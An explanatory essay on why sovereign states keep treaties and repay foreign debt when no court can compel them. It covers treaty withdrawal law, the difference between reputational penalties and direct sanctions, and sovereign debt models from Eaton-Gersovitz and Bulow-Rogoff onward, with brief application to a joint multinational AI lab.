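# Reputation and direct sanctions as ways of holding states to their commitments, from sovereign debt to a joint AI lab

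## What can hold a state to its promise when no court can compel it?

States sign treaties with one another on trade, arms and pollution, join organisations with budgets and rules, and borrow from private lenders by selling bonds, which are tradeable promises to pay fixed sums on fixed dates. When a company breaks such a promise, the other side can sue it, and if the company still refuses to pay, court officers can seize its bank balance, machines or buildings. Seizure mostly fails against a sovereign state, which answers to no higher authority on its own territory. Economists and lawyers have therefore looked for other reasons why governments repay their loans and stay in their treaties, and much of their argument is about two of these, fear of being distrusted and fear of being punished.

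In a joint AI lab, several governments would own and oversee the development of the most capable AI systems. Any member might one day think it would gain more by leaving and building such systems alone, and no court could force it to stay.

### Why courts cannot do the job

Under the rule of sovereign immunity, one state's courts may not judge another state, at least for what it does as a government, and may not freely seize its property. United Nations members stated in the preamble to a 2004 convention on immunity that states generally accept this rule as customary law, which binds them even if they have signed no treaty.

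The International Court of Justice's *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012) is the leading modern judgment on state immunity. Italian courts had let victims of Nazi Germany's wartime crimes, and their descendants, sue Germany for compensation. They had also allowed a legal charge on Villa Vigoni, a cultural centre in Italy owned by the German state, to help Greek claimants collect on a judgment about a massacre in the village of Distomo. The Court found that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. It also held that immunity from suit and immunity from seizure have separate rules, so a claimant who overcomes the first must still overcome the second. Italian courts continued to hear such claims after the ruling, and Germany brought a second case in April 2022.

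Creditors can sue a foreign state more easily than war victims can, because immunity from suit has wide exceptions for commercial dealings, and governments that borrow abroad commonly waive it and accept the law of New York or England. However, Martinez, Roch and colleagues (2022), in *Sovereign Debt*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund, explain that a foreign court cannot dictate repayment. It can give a creditor the right to seize the state's assets towards the debt, and courts have done so more often since the 1990s. But most of a state's assets are inside its own borders, where the government will not let creditors seize them, and creditors who have tried to seize assets have had limited success.

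The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, hears a dispute between states only if every state in the case has consented. The Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) lists three ways to consent. A state can accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in advance, towards any other state that has done the same. It can sign a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. Or it can agree to submit a particular dispute after it has arisen. According to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), only 74 of 193 members have accepted compulsory jurisdiction, though more than 300 treaties contain clauses that send disputes to the Court.

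A state can also withdraw its consent. The United States accepted compulsory jurisdiction in 1946 and withdrew in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it over American support for rebels there. If a losing state ignores a judgment, the winner's recourse is to ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, but each of the five permanent members has a veto. The United States lost to Nicaragua in 1986 and then vetoed a resolution that called on it to comply.

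### Breaking a treaty and leaving one

A government that no longer wants to carry out a treaty can break it or leave it. Breach means violating an obligation while it still holds. Exit ends the obligation first, through an open and formal act, and is usually lawful.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the rules for performing and leaving treaties. Article 26 contains the basic principle that parties must perform a treaty in good faith for as long as it is in force. Article 54 allows a state to withdraw in the way the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If a treaty has no clause on withdrawal or termination, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state that relies on either exception must give at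 least twelve months' notice.

Article 56 rarely applies, because most modern treaties have an exit clause. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not, and when North Korea announced in 1997 that it was leaving, the UN's Human Rights Committee took the view that no party could denounce the treaty. Lawyers still disagree about which treaties without an exit clause imply a right to leave, according to *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), the standard study of the subject.

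If a state seriously breaches a treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties entitles the other parties to suspend or end the treaty, and injured states may respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful. A state that withdraws lawfully faces neither response, because withdrawing is not a breach. Under Article 70, it owes no further performance once its withdrawal takes effect, though it remains responsible for what it did or owed before then. A government that stops performing without following the withdrawal procedure correctly is still a party and is therefore in breach.

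Helfer asks why a state would leave a treaty openly when it could often cheat in secret, and offers several answers. An announced exit can win concessions from the other members or please voters at home, and it spares the state the treaty's own penalties. But the state also gives up its seat, which a secret cheater keeps.

Negotiators draft exit clauses knowing that a country could attract foreign investment in factories, lawfully denounce the treaty that protects it, and then seize the factories. Many investment treaties therefore forbid withdrawal for the first ten years. The model investment treaty that the United States adopted in 2004 also protects existing investments for ten years after the treaty ends. These terms still allow a state to leave, but they make leaving much less profitable.

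### Three costs of walking away

If courts cannot make a state keep its promise, the consequences of leaving have to. There are three kinds of consequences, which people often lump together as "reputation". To see how they differ, suppose a dozen farmers in a village jointly own a combine harvester, and one quits in the spring without paying his share of the winter's repairs.

A state that leaves a treaty loses the benefits of membership, even if nobody is angry with it or thinks worse of it. Helfer lists the right to send delegates to the treaty's conferences, to use its procedures for settling disputes and to place nationals on its supervisory bodies. How much else the state loses depends on whether the remaining members can exclude it. A country that quits a free-trade area can lose its low tariffs immediately, whereas one that quits a treaty on the ozone layer still benefits from the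 other members' efforts to protect it.

The farmer then asks a neighbour who has heard about the repair bill to sell him seed on credit, and the neighbour insists on cash. This is a reputational penalty, in which he loses future dealings because others no longer trust his word. He might have avoided it by giving notice and paying what he owed. When a state breaks its word, others decline to sign treaties with it, or sign only with extra guarantees. Some writers on AI expect this penalty to be a strong reason for states to comply. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train an AI system, and assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties for violating it, so their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation is worth most if states with and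 without advanced AI continue to gain from trade with each other, which is uncertain.

Finally, one of the remaining farmers owns the track to the quitter's far field and puts a gate across it. This is a direct sanction, harm imposed on purpose through a power unrelated to the harvester. Helfer calls such measures between states "extra-treaty sanctions", such as trade restrictions and the withholding of military or financial aid. A state that lawfully leaves a treaty may still face them. After North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, pointed out that the Security Council could still act against it. American law authorises trade sanctions against countries that defy international whaling rules, even countries that never joined the whaling convention or have left it, but the studies Helfer cites found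 no case in which the United States had imposed them on a whaling state.

Reputational penalties and direct sanctions can look alike, since in both cases somebody refuses to deal. They differ in whether the refusal would make sense for someone who bore no grudge. A seed merchant who doubts he will be paid protects himself by asking for cash. The farmer with the gate gains nothing by refusing, and may lose a customer or a friend. A reputational penalty therefore requires only that others change their beliefs, while a direct sanction requires somebody willing to go to some trouble to inflict it, and loss of membership benefits requires neither.

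### When it pays to stay

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it even though nobody can force it to. The usual starting point is the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the players expect to meet repeatedly, a player who defects today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow, which gives each a reason to cooperate.

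The weighing can be put in one line of algebra. Let G be the one-off gain that a state gets from leaving now. Let L be what leaving costs it each year, beginning next year and going on for ever. Let d be its discount factor, the value today of one unit received a year from now, a number between 0 and 1. A loss of L next year then weighs dL today, the same loss a year later weighs d²L, and so on. The total is

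S = dL + d²L + d³L + …

Multiplying every term by d gives dS = d²L + d³L + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves S − dS = dL, and therefore S = dL/(1 − d). The state stays if the gain is no larger than this sum:

**G ≤ dL/(1 − d)**

If L = 10 and d = 0.95, the first year's loss counts as 9.5 today, the second year's as about 9.0 and the third year's as about 8.6. The endless series adds up to 9.5/0.05 = 190, so a yearly loss of 10 deters a state from breaking its promise for any one-off gain below 190. As a check, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.3 per cent, and 190 invested at that rate yields 10 a year for ever. A state offered exactly 190 could therefore replace each year's loss and would break even.

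The result depends heavily on patience. With d = 0.9 the same yearly loss deters gains only up to 90, and with d = 0.8 only up to 40. The relevant d is that of the people in office, and Martinez and colleagues note that a politician who cares mainly about her own term may give little weight to costs that fall after it. The deterrent also shrinks if the punishment ends. If the others forgive the breach after five years, so that the yearly loss of 10 stops, the deterrent at d = 0.95 falls from 190 to about 43.

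G will also change over time. A government may sign when it would gain 50 by leaving, then find ten years later that a new invention or a change in the balance of power has raised that gain to 300. An agreement is self-enforcing only while the inequality holds for every member. Each member also has to compare G and L separately for open exit and for secret breach. A member that cheats keeps its membership benefits until it is caught, so its expected L is small if detection is unlikely. Many members may therefore prefer to break a treaty that none of them wants to leave.

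L is the sum of the three losses. Suppose it is 10 a year, made up of 6 in lost membership benefits, 3 in reputational penalty and 1 in direct sanctions. At d = 0.95, the lost benefits alone would deter a state from leaving for a gain of up to 114, the reputational penalty for up to 57, and the sanctions for up to 19. If the gain is 150, the reputational penalty is needed to keep the state in, because the other two losses together deter only gains up to 133. If the gain is 100, those two are enough, and an observer who thought the state stayed to protect its reputation would be wrong.

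Foreign debt is a cleaner case, because the borrower already has the money and loses no membership benefit by refusing to repay. Only distrust and punishment can make it worse off for defaulting. *Enough Potential Repudiation*, Gelpern and Panizza's 2022 survey of the economics and law of sovereign debt, traces most of the theory to the problem that immunity leaves a government unable to commit itself, so it will repay only if it expects to lose more by defaulting. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued in 1989 that distrust alone could not cause a large enough loss. Gelpern and Panizza observe that governments of poor and middle-income countries nonetheless borrow far more than theories built on immunity predict.

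## Can the threat of losing credit make a government repay?

In the 1970s, commercial banks lent heavily to the governments of poor and middle-income countries. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) estimates that 96 such countries owed private creditors 32 billion dollars in long-term debt in 1972 and 161 billion in 1978. Earlier lenders had fared badly. At the end of 1935, borrowers were in default on the interest on 77 per cent of the Latin American dollar loans that Americans held. Lawsuits offered creditors little help, and creditors' governments had rarely sent troops to collect, even before 1929. Eaton and Gersovitz therefore looked for a reason to repay that didn't depend on courts or force, and argued that a government may repay because it wants to borrow again.

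### Why a borrower might want to stay in good standing

Eaton and Gersovitz illustrate the idea with a country that borrows after a crop failure and repays after a good harvest. Its government repays because the crops may fail again, and lenders may refuse to lend to it then if it has defaulted. In the simplest version of their model, a government that defaults is permanently excluded from the credit market.

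Suppose a country's income alternates between 80 in bad years and 120 in good years, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. The country borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 21 in the next good year, so it consumes 100 in bad years and 99 in good ones. In a good year the government could keep the 21 and let its people consume 120. But if it can then never borrow again, and has no other way to even out its income, they will consume only 80 in every later bad year.

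Whether a government gains by defaulting depends on how much more extra consumption is worth in a lean year than in a fat one. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little, and often represent this by measuring well-being as the natural logarithm of consumption. On that measure, consuming 120 instead of 99 is a gain of 0.192, and consuming 80 instead of 100 is a loss of 0.223. The loss comes a year later, so with a discount factor of 0.95 it counts as 0.212 today, which is still more than the gain. The same comparison recurs every two years, so the government does better to repay. A government with a discount factor below about 0.86 would default.

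Larger loans make default more tempting, because the borrower keeps more by not repaying. With a discount factor of 0.95, this country would repay a loan of 29 but not one of 30. Lenders who understand its position will stop at about 29, which Eaton and Gersovitz call its credit ceiling. If its income moved only between 90 and 110, the ceiling would fall to just under 10, because the country would suffer less without loans. A volatile income can therefore make a country a safer borrower, but this effect is clear-cut only when the swings are predictable. If bad years can come in a row, a loan may fall due while the country is still poor, when repaying hurts most. Greater volatility then makes losing credit hurt more but also makes such a run of bad years more likely, so its net effect on the ceiling is unclear.

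The threat of exclusion supports loans that smooth out ups and downs better than it supports loans for development. Eaton, Gersovitz and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Pure Theory of Country Risk*, point out that exclusion is a threat only while the country still expects to need money from its lenders. A poor country that borrows to build railways and power stations has no further use for foreign capital once it has built all those that earn more than the interest rate. With only repayments left, it will default, and lenders who foresee this will refuse the first loan. The same reasoning rules out lending if everyone knows what year the relationship will end. A fast-growing country has a similar problem, because it wants to borrow now and repay when it is rich, and by then it may never need to borrow again.

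Lenders must also be willing to carry out the threat. Eaton and colleagues argue that competing lenders lose nothing by refusing a loan, because they earn no more than the market return on any loan. In a reputational equilibrium, new lenders also stay away because lending to a defaulter would be unprofitable. This refusal doesn't depend on a wish to punish, so it is a reputational penalty in the sense used so far.

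In the model, a defaulting government can still protect itself against bad years by saving in good ones. Eaton and Gersovitz recognized this, and mention foreign reserves, financial investments abroad and, for a country exposed to drought, irrigation dams. They answered that creditors might confiscate whatever a defaulter held abroad, so it might have to save in assets that pay no interest, such as gold. But confiscation is a direct sanction. Aguiar and Amador (2013), in *Sovereign Debt: A Review*, ask why a defaulter that has lost only its reputation cannot go on saving in world markets.

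### Default, then save

Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff based their reply on that opening. Suppose the country whose income is 80 in bad years and 120 in good years defaults in a good year, and creditors cannot seize its money abroad. Instead of paying its lenders the 21 it owes, it deposits 19.05 in a foreign bank at 5 per cent and spends the other 1.95. A year later the deposit has grown to 20, exactly what the country would have borrowed. In the next good year it deposits 19.05 again, and so on.

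| What the country does | Consumption in good years | Consumption in bad years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither borrows nor saves | 120 | 80 |
| Borrows 20 and repays 21 | 99 | 100 |
| Defaults, then saves 19.05 | 100.95 | 100 |

After defaulting, the country consumes 1.95 more in every good year and no less in any other year, so it loses nothing by being unable to borrow. It needs no savings to start with, because it can make the first deposit from the payment it has just withheld. At 5 per cent interest, a gain of 1.95 now and every second year afterwards is worth 21 today, which is exactly the debt it defaulted on.

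Unlike the previous calculation, this one does not depend on patience or on how much people dislike lean years. Any government that prefers more to less will take a plan that gives it more in some years and the same in the rest, so making the government more patient does not restore its reason to repay.

Lenders can make the same calculation, so they will expect a default in the first good year and will not lend 20 in the bad year before it. The country then suffers a real loss, but only in that first bad year, when it has to live on 80. From the next good year, it can save enough to spend 100.95 in good years and 100 in bad ones.

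### The proof in general

In this example the country knows what it will earn. Real governments face surprises, and a plain bank deposit pays the same whether the harvest fails or not. *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (Bulow and Rogoff 1988, a working paper published in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 1989) therefore lets the defaulter buy insurance. In a cash-in-advance contract, the country pays first and receives money later, in an amount that can depend on events. The contract must earn the investor the market rate of interest on average, and it must never require the country to pay anything more after the first payment. If good and bad years are equally likely, for example, the country could pay 19.05 today for a contract that pays out 40 after a bad year and nothing after a good one. The average payout is 20, which is 19.05 plus interest at 5 per cent. The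 investor does not have to trust the country, because it already has the country's money, and the country can rely on the investor because courts in the investor's own country will enforce the contract.

Bulow and Rogoff call the loan a reputation contract. It is an understanding, perhaps unwritten, about what the country will pay or receive in every circumstance. If the country breaks it, creditors cannot seize anything or obstruct trade. At worst, nobody will ever make such a contract with the country again.

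The proof compares the country's debt with the value of its future income. Let y be its income in a given year and P its net payment to lenders that year, which is negative when it borrows. Let W be the expected present value of its income from that year on, and D the same value for its net payments. In the example, W is about 2,110 in good years and 2,090 in bad ones. D is 21 at the start of a good year, when a repayment is due, and 0 at the start of a bad year.

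Since no one can owe more than everything they will ever earn, D is never larger than W. Bulow and Rogoff use k for the highest ratio of D to W along the path. The time to default is when the ratio reaches k, which in the example happens in good years, at 21/2,110, or just under 1 per cent.

The country stops paying its lenders at the peak and starts a fund abroad, made up of cash-in-advance contracts. It plans to hold in the fund, at the start of each year,

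**F = kW − D**

where D is now the debt that it would have had if it had gone on honouring the loan. The fund starts at zero, because D equals kW at the peak. It can never fall below zero afterwards, because D is never above kW. The country can therefore hold the fund without ever owing anybody money.

It remains to find out what the fund costs. A claim to future income loses this year's income and then earns interest, so next year's W is on average (1 + r)(W − y), where r is the interest rate. In the same way, next year's D is on average (1 + r)(D − P). Multiplying the first expression by k and subtracting the second gives

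**average F next year = (1 + r)(F + P − ky)**

An account grows this way if its owner pays in P − ky this year and it then earns the market rate of interest. Under the loan, the country would have had to pay its lenders P. Now it pays only P − ky into its own fund, so it consumes ky more. When P is negative, the country instead withdraws more from the fund than it could have borrowed.

A country with any positive debt at its peak therefore does better by defaulting there, in that year and every year after. Lenders know this and will not let the debt arise. The only value of k that leaves no reason to default is zero. This is Bulow and Rogoff's Theorem 1:

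**D ≤ 0 in every year, if reputation for repayment is all that supports the loan**

For the country in the example, ky is 1.19 in good years and 0.80 in bad ones, so the country consumes about 100.2 in good years and 100.8 in bad ones. These figures differ from the 100.95 and 100 in the table because the general proof spreads the gain over all years in proportion to income. The present value of the gain is again 21.

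The plan in the table follows a later version of the proof. *Sovereign debt and incentives to default with uninsurable risks* (Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis, 2017) starts with a country that faces no uncertainty and defines b as the money it would need to be able to pay off its debt in any one future year it chose. In the example, b is 21 at the start of a good year, when that much is due, and 20 at the start of a bad year, because 20 grows to 21 by the time the next repayment is due. The defaulter holds b minus its scheduled debt, so it has nothing at the start of a good year and 20 at the start of a bad one. It gains whenever b falls in present value, which happens when the debt has peaked and the country would have had to start paying it down.

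Bloise and colleagues use this to show what kind of debt the argument might not cover. The present value of b must never fall, so the country can never really start repaying and must keep borrowing to cover both principal and interest. A debt of 21 that grew this way at 5 per cent would, after 95 years, exceed the value of everything the country in the example would ever earn. Debt that must stay within the value of future income therefore cannot grow like that for ever.

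### Debt that rests on penalties

Governments do borrow, and Bulow and Rogoff concluded that something other than a record of repayment must support the loans. Their second theorem allows lenders to impose a penalty in each year that the country is in default, for example by obstructing its exports. If π₀ is the penalty this year, π₁ the penalty next year, and so on, Theorem 2 sets the limit at

**D ≤ expected value of π₀ + π₁/(1 + r) + π₂/(1 + r)² + …**

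The proof applies the earlier steps to the part of the debt that exceeds this sum. Only the country's reputation supports that part, so the country can default, accept the penalties and still be better off.

Suppose lenders could reduce the example country's income by 1 unit a year, beginning in the year it defaults. At 5 per cent interest, those penalties are worth 21 today, just enough to support the loan it had before. A penalty of half a unit a year would support a repayment of 10.5 and therefore a loan of only 10. A long record of prompt repayment would not raise either limit. These limits may even be too high, since Bulow and Rogoff add that a debtor can often bargain with its creditors for a reduction.

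One unit is 1 per cent of the country's average income, but it supports a debt of about a fifth of a year's income if the threat lasts for ever.

Bulow and Rogoff thought that, in practice, governments repay because of the legal and political rights lenders have in their own countries. They expected default to hurt a country mainly by reducing its trade. In their view, a defaulter cannot switch to cash-in-advance contracts because existing creditors can seize the assets it places in world capital markets. They proposed testing their explanation by looking at which country's law governs loans. If only reputation mattered, lenders should be just as willing to have disputes heard in the borrower's courts, but if legal rights matter, loans should fall under the law of the main creditor countries. Loans are commonly made under New York or English law, which fits the legal explanation, but this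 is weak evidence because lenders might also prefer those courts for honest disagreements about what a contract means.

Martins-da-Rocha and Vailakis (2014), in *Self-Enforcing Debt, Reputation, and the Role of Interest Rates*, accept the result of Theorem 2 but question what it shows about why countries repay. In their model, borrowing and lending determine the interest rate, and a country that defaults loses a fixed share of its income. As before, the debt limit equals the present value of that lost share. But in one example, as the share shrinks towards zero, the interest rate falls towards the growth rate and the value of future income rises without limit. The debt limit, which is the share multiplied by that value, stays well above zero. A country would hardly pay so much to avoid losing almost nothing, so they attribute part of the debt to the fear of losing credit. To separate the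 two motives, they ask how much a country would pay to avoid the lost income if it could keep borrowing either way. The objection has less force in the case Bulow and Rogoff had in mind, a country too small to affect interest rates. For such a country, the value of future income stays fixed as the share shrinks, so the debt limit also falls towards zero.

Economists who simulate defaults have largely followed Theorem 2 in practice. They still work in the framework of Eaton and Gersovitz, but usually add a direct loss of income during default. In *Sovereign debt and default risk*, a textbook chapter, Hatchondo and Martinez note that such models often also bar the defaulter from borrowing for a random number of years, which makes little difference to the results. Their simplest version has two periods, and a government that defaults loses a fixed share of its income in the second. If the share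 is a tenth and the debt is 10, the government repays only if its income is at least 100. With a longer horizon and the loss adjusted to fit Mexican data, their model reproduces Mexico's average debt of 43 per cent of annual output and its average interest premium of 3.2 percentage points.

Hatchondo and Martinez chose the size of the loss to produce that fit, so the fit does not show that default causes a loss that large. They explain that the loss is hard to measure directly because recessions cause defaults as well as result from them. The model also does not identify the source of the loss, which could be obstructed trade, damage to domestic banks or distrust in other dealings.

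### What the proof needs

Theorem 1 is a statement about a model, and it applies to a real borrower only as far as that borrower resembles the one in the proof. The main assumptions are these:

- The country is too small to affect the world interest rate, and many foreign investors compete for its business.
- The value of all its future income is finite, which for steady growth means that the interest rate is higher than the growth rate.
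- After a default it can still hold assets abroad, out of its creditors' reach, and foreign investors keep their promises to it.
- It can buy contracts whose payouts depend on the same events as the payments under the loan.
- Investors can observe its output, its investment and its payments.
- It prefers more consumption to less.

The second assumption rules out a country that could keep repaying old loans with new ones forever. If income grew faster than interest accumulated, the debt could grow at the interest rate and still shrink relative to income, so the country would never have to start paying from its own income. Several later models restore a role for reputation by dropping one of these assumptions, or by assuming that a country that defaults also loses trust outside lending.

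The assumption about assets abroad is the least realistic. Bulow and Rogoff use it to isolate what reputation can achieve on its own, not to describe what defaulters can do. A defaulter whose foreign assets are safe from seizure can save, and so has no reason to fear exclusion from credit. Exclusion may hurt a great deal if creditors can seize those assets, but only because they have that power. Creditors who try to seize state assets have had limited success, so many defaulters should be able to save at least part of what they need.

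### The limits that Bulow and Rogoff concede

One section of their paper covers cases that the theorems do not settle, and for most of these they argue that the exception is small.

One possible exception is private information. Suppose investors can see what a country produces but not how much it invests. A default might lead them to suspect that it has been investing too little, so they would expect more bad years and charge more for insurance against them. The defaulter could still switch to cash-in-advance contracts, but on worse terms, and the threat of those terms might be enough to sustain some lending. Bulow and Rogoff could not prove that their result holds in this case, though they conjectured that its logic would. They also doubted that the problem mattered much, because the shocks affect a whole economy and a government's major lenders probably know as much about them as its own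 leaders do.

A second difficulty is that some shocks are visible to everyone but cannot be written into a contract, perhaps because a court could not verify them. A lender who knows the country well might informally accept a smaller payment after such a shock. A country that defaulted would lose that leniency and could not buy equivalent insurance. Bulow and Rogoff reply that it is hard to think of an event that a large pool of competing lenders could observe but no contract could describe. Many of a small country's risks also depend on events elsewhere. A copper exporter, for instance, can use world markets to hedge against a fall in the price of copper. A country whose income varies only with the seasons can predict its needs and does not require insurance.

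Bloise and colleagues examined this second difficulty and found that the result can fail. In their model some risks are uninsurable, so a future income that depends on them has a range of possible prices consistent with the market. They prove that reputation still cannot sustain debt if the country's future income has a finite value even at the most optimistic price in that range and a technical condition about the distant future holds. If the most optimistic value is infinite, some debt may be sustainable. A defaulter might have to hold assets through long stretches of falling value before a bad year arrived, and building up enough of them could be prohibitively expensive. A country that can borrow has a cheaper way to cover the same risk, and may repay in order to keep it. Incomplete insurance alone, however, is not enough to make debt sustainable. Bloise and colleagues cite work by Adrien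 Auclert and Matthew Rognlie that extends the no-debt result to a country whose only asset is an ordinary risk-free bond, provided that the interest rate is constant and positive.

A country may also repay because its lenders are hard to replace. If its present banks know its economy better than others do, or handle its payments more cheaply, it loses something by defaulting on them even if new banks are ready to serve it. Bulow and Rogoff accept that this loss can support a loan, up to the real cost of moving the country's business elsewhere. If moving would cost the equivalent of 2 million dollars, fear of losing those banks could support a debt of at most 2 million dollars. They thought such costs must be small compared with the debts that developing countries actually had.

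The last exception is that a default might damage a country's general standing, so that governments which had kept their tariffs low in return for its cooperation would raise them. Bulow and Rogoff grant that this could support lending, and apply Theorem 2 to it. The country can borrow up to the cost of the resulting trade war, so if a trade war would do little damage, the loan must be small. They do not deny that reputation plays a role in international relations. They claim only that a good record of repaying foreign loans does not by itself help a small country to borrow. In their formula, a lost trade deal has the same weight whether the other government withdrew it as a punishment or because it no longer trusted the defaulter.

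## Under what conditions does reputation work after all?

The defaulter in Bulow and Rogoff's proof stops paying its lenders and pays into a fund abroad instead. Defaulting this way works only if the fund is safe, earns a decent return and covers the same risks as the loan did. The default must also not harm the country's other dealings. Economists have questioned each condition. They mostly accept the mathematics and change an assumption, so their arguments depend on whether the new assumption describes real governments and lenders better.

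### Bankers who can cheat too

Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts abroad will make a foreign bank return the example country's deposit. *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* (Kehoe and Cole, 1994) compares two extremes. Reputation supports no borrowing if bankers must honour their contracts with governments, but it can support a great deal if bankers can default on governments.

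When banks have to honour deposits, a country benefits from a good relationship with them only temporarily, because sooner or later it can do just as well by saving. When banks can cheat, the country needs their goodwill whether it borrows or saves, because a bank that holds a defaulter's deposit can simply keep it, and the country is back to living on 80 in every bad year. Good standing then stays valuable, and the fear of losing it can deter default much as Eaton and Gersovitz thought.

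But why would a bank cheat a defaulter it might prefer to keep as a customer? Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, answer with a model in which nobody can force anyone to pay. A borrower whose income varies at random deals with one or more lenders whose incomes are steady. Goods cannot be stored from one year to the next, and everyone knows what everyone else has done. Each year, any of them can give goods to any other, but will do so only if continuing the relationship is worth more than the payment.

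Borrower and lender would both gain from starting afresh after a default, so the threat of never trading again is not believable, though it could otherwise keep both sides honest. Kletzer and Wright therefore look for punishments that are renegotiation-proof, meaning that after a breach the parties cannot find another workable arrangement that all of them prefer to the punishment. They propose a moratorium in which the lender pays nothing until the borrower has made a payment that gives the lender the whole gain from resuming the relationship. A lender who fails to pay faces the same treatment from the borrower.

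Suppose the example country, with a discount factor of 0.95, defaults in a good year. In the bad year that follows, its lender advances nothing and it consumes 80. When the next good year comes, the lender offers to resume, but on worse terms. The country must now pay 21.5 instead of 21 in each good year, and it receives 18.5 instead of 20 in each bad one. It would then consume about 98.5 every year, which on the logarithmic measure of well-being is worth as much to it as having no loans and consuming 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. The default therefore costs the country as much as permanent exclusion would, although it goes without a loan for only one bad year. The lender has no reason to return to the old terms, because the new ones are better for it.

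A rival lender could spoil this by offering the defaulter better terms. Kletzer and Wright's solution is to "cheat the cheater". When the country's first repayment to the rival falls due, the original lender offers to take the country back for a smaller payment. The country accepts and leaves the rival unpaid. The rival can foresee this, so it never lends. If the defaulter tries depositing money with a new bank instead, that fails for a similar reason, since the bank does best to keep the money. Kletzer and Wright point to Avner Greif's research on the Maghribi traders, medieval merchants who punished cheats in this way.

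The rival lender's refusal is a reputational penalty, since it stays away only to avoid losing its money. It bases that decision on what the country did and on what the other lenders will do next, without having learned anything about the country's character.

Kletzer and Wright also use the model to explain the form of loans to governments. A lender that cannot bind itself will never pay out on an insurance policy that has become a pure loss, so the model predicts lending and rules out some kinds of insurance. It also predicts short-term loans that the parties renegotiate repeatedly. The written contract mainly identifies the parties, so that other lenders know not to deal with the country until it has settled with its first lender.

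This works only if the government is patient enough. Kletzer and Wright calculate how patient it must be in an example where output varies by about 4 per cent around its average, as it did in Latin America in the 1980s, and people strongly dislike swings in consumption (their coefficient of relative risk aversion is 4, compared with 1 under the logarithmic measure). Some lending is possible if the government's discount factor is above 0.92, and the government can smooth consumption completely from 0.96. Under the logarithmic measure, the threshold for any lending rises to about 0.98. A government that expects to lose office within a few years is unlikely to be that patient.

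The assumption that goods cannot be stored matters even more. If the example country could store 20 at home in each good year, it could default and consume 100 every year, compared with 99 in good years and 100 in bad ones under the loan. It would be better off even if the stored goods earned nothing, because it would no longer pay interest. Storage is a poorer substitute for the loan when bad years can come in a row, since three of them would require a store of 60. But many governments can also buy bonds in countries whose courts make borrowers pay, and for them Bulow and Rogoff's assumption is closer to the truth. The argument that reputation works fits best where no court protects either the lender or the borrower.

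### When saving pays too little

A defaulter with a safe bank account may still be no better off if the account pays too little interest. In *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni 2009), the only penalty for default is the loss of future credit, but the interest rate is low enough that borrowers still prefer to repay.

The example country shows why. At 5 per cent interest, defaulting leaves it 1.95 better off in every good year. At zero interest, it owes 20 in a good year and has to deposit 20 to replace its next loan, so it gains nothing by defaulting. At minus 1 per cent, it owes 19.80 but has to deposit 20.20 to have 20 a year later, so it loses 0.40 in every good year by defaulting.

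Income in the example does not grow. If income and loans both grow at a steady rate, the country breaks even on default when the interest rate equals the growth rate. Its next loan would be larger than its last, so a country that defaults must save more to replace it. At 3 per cent growth, default stops being profitable once the interest rate falls to 3 per cent.

This reply drops the assumption that a country's future income has a finite value. Hellwig and Lorenzoni show that in their model a borrower at its debt limit can always repay old loans with new ones. They also prove that such debt supports the same outcomes as government debt with no future taxes behind it, or as a bubble, an asset that people value only because they expect to resell it.

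The comparison with bubbles also shows that the arrangement is fragile. Each lender lends because it expects another to take over the debt later. If lenders stop expecting this, they stop lending. Even a borrower with a spotless reputation then has no reason to repay what it already owes, and the debt collapses.

The condition has to hold into the distant future, so a country does not meet it just by growing at 6 per cent a year now while safe foreign bonds pay 3. A country that always outgrew everyone else would end up as most of the world economy. Bulow and Rogoff note that their proof needs only slight changes if they assume a finite value for the whole world's income, net of investment, instead of for the country's own. Interest rates would therefore have to stay low relative to world growth indefinitely, not just for a few decades, or lenders would have to believe that they would.

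### Defaults that lenders excuse

Grossman and Van Huyck (1985) argued in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* that most defaults are not broken promises. Governments tend to default in recognisably bad times, usually pay part of what they owe, and can often borrow again soon afterwards. Grossman and Van Huyck concluded that lenders had understood all along that a borrower might pay less after a disaster.

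An excusable default is a payment shortfall that lenders expected in the circumstances. Repudiation is a failure to pay what lenders expected in the circumstances, and only repudiation destroys the borrower's reputation.

Lenders charge in advance for excusable defaults. Suppose they lend 100 for a year, safe assets yield 5 per cent, and everybody understands that in one year out of ten a disaster will cut the repayment to 60. To match the safe return, the lenders need the government to promise 110, because nine payments of 110 and one of 60 average 105. In ordinary years, the government pays 5 more than it would on a safe loan, and in the disaster year it pays 45 less. The extra 5 is an insurance premium. If the government paid only 60 in an ordinary year, it would be taking an insurance payout without a disaster.

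Grossman and Van Huyck argue that a state buying ordinary insurance would need many small insurers, and that making them pay after a disaster would be costly. A loan avoids this problem because the state receives the money first. The state can also cut its payments without waiting for anyone to verify the disaster.

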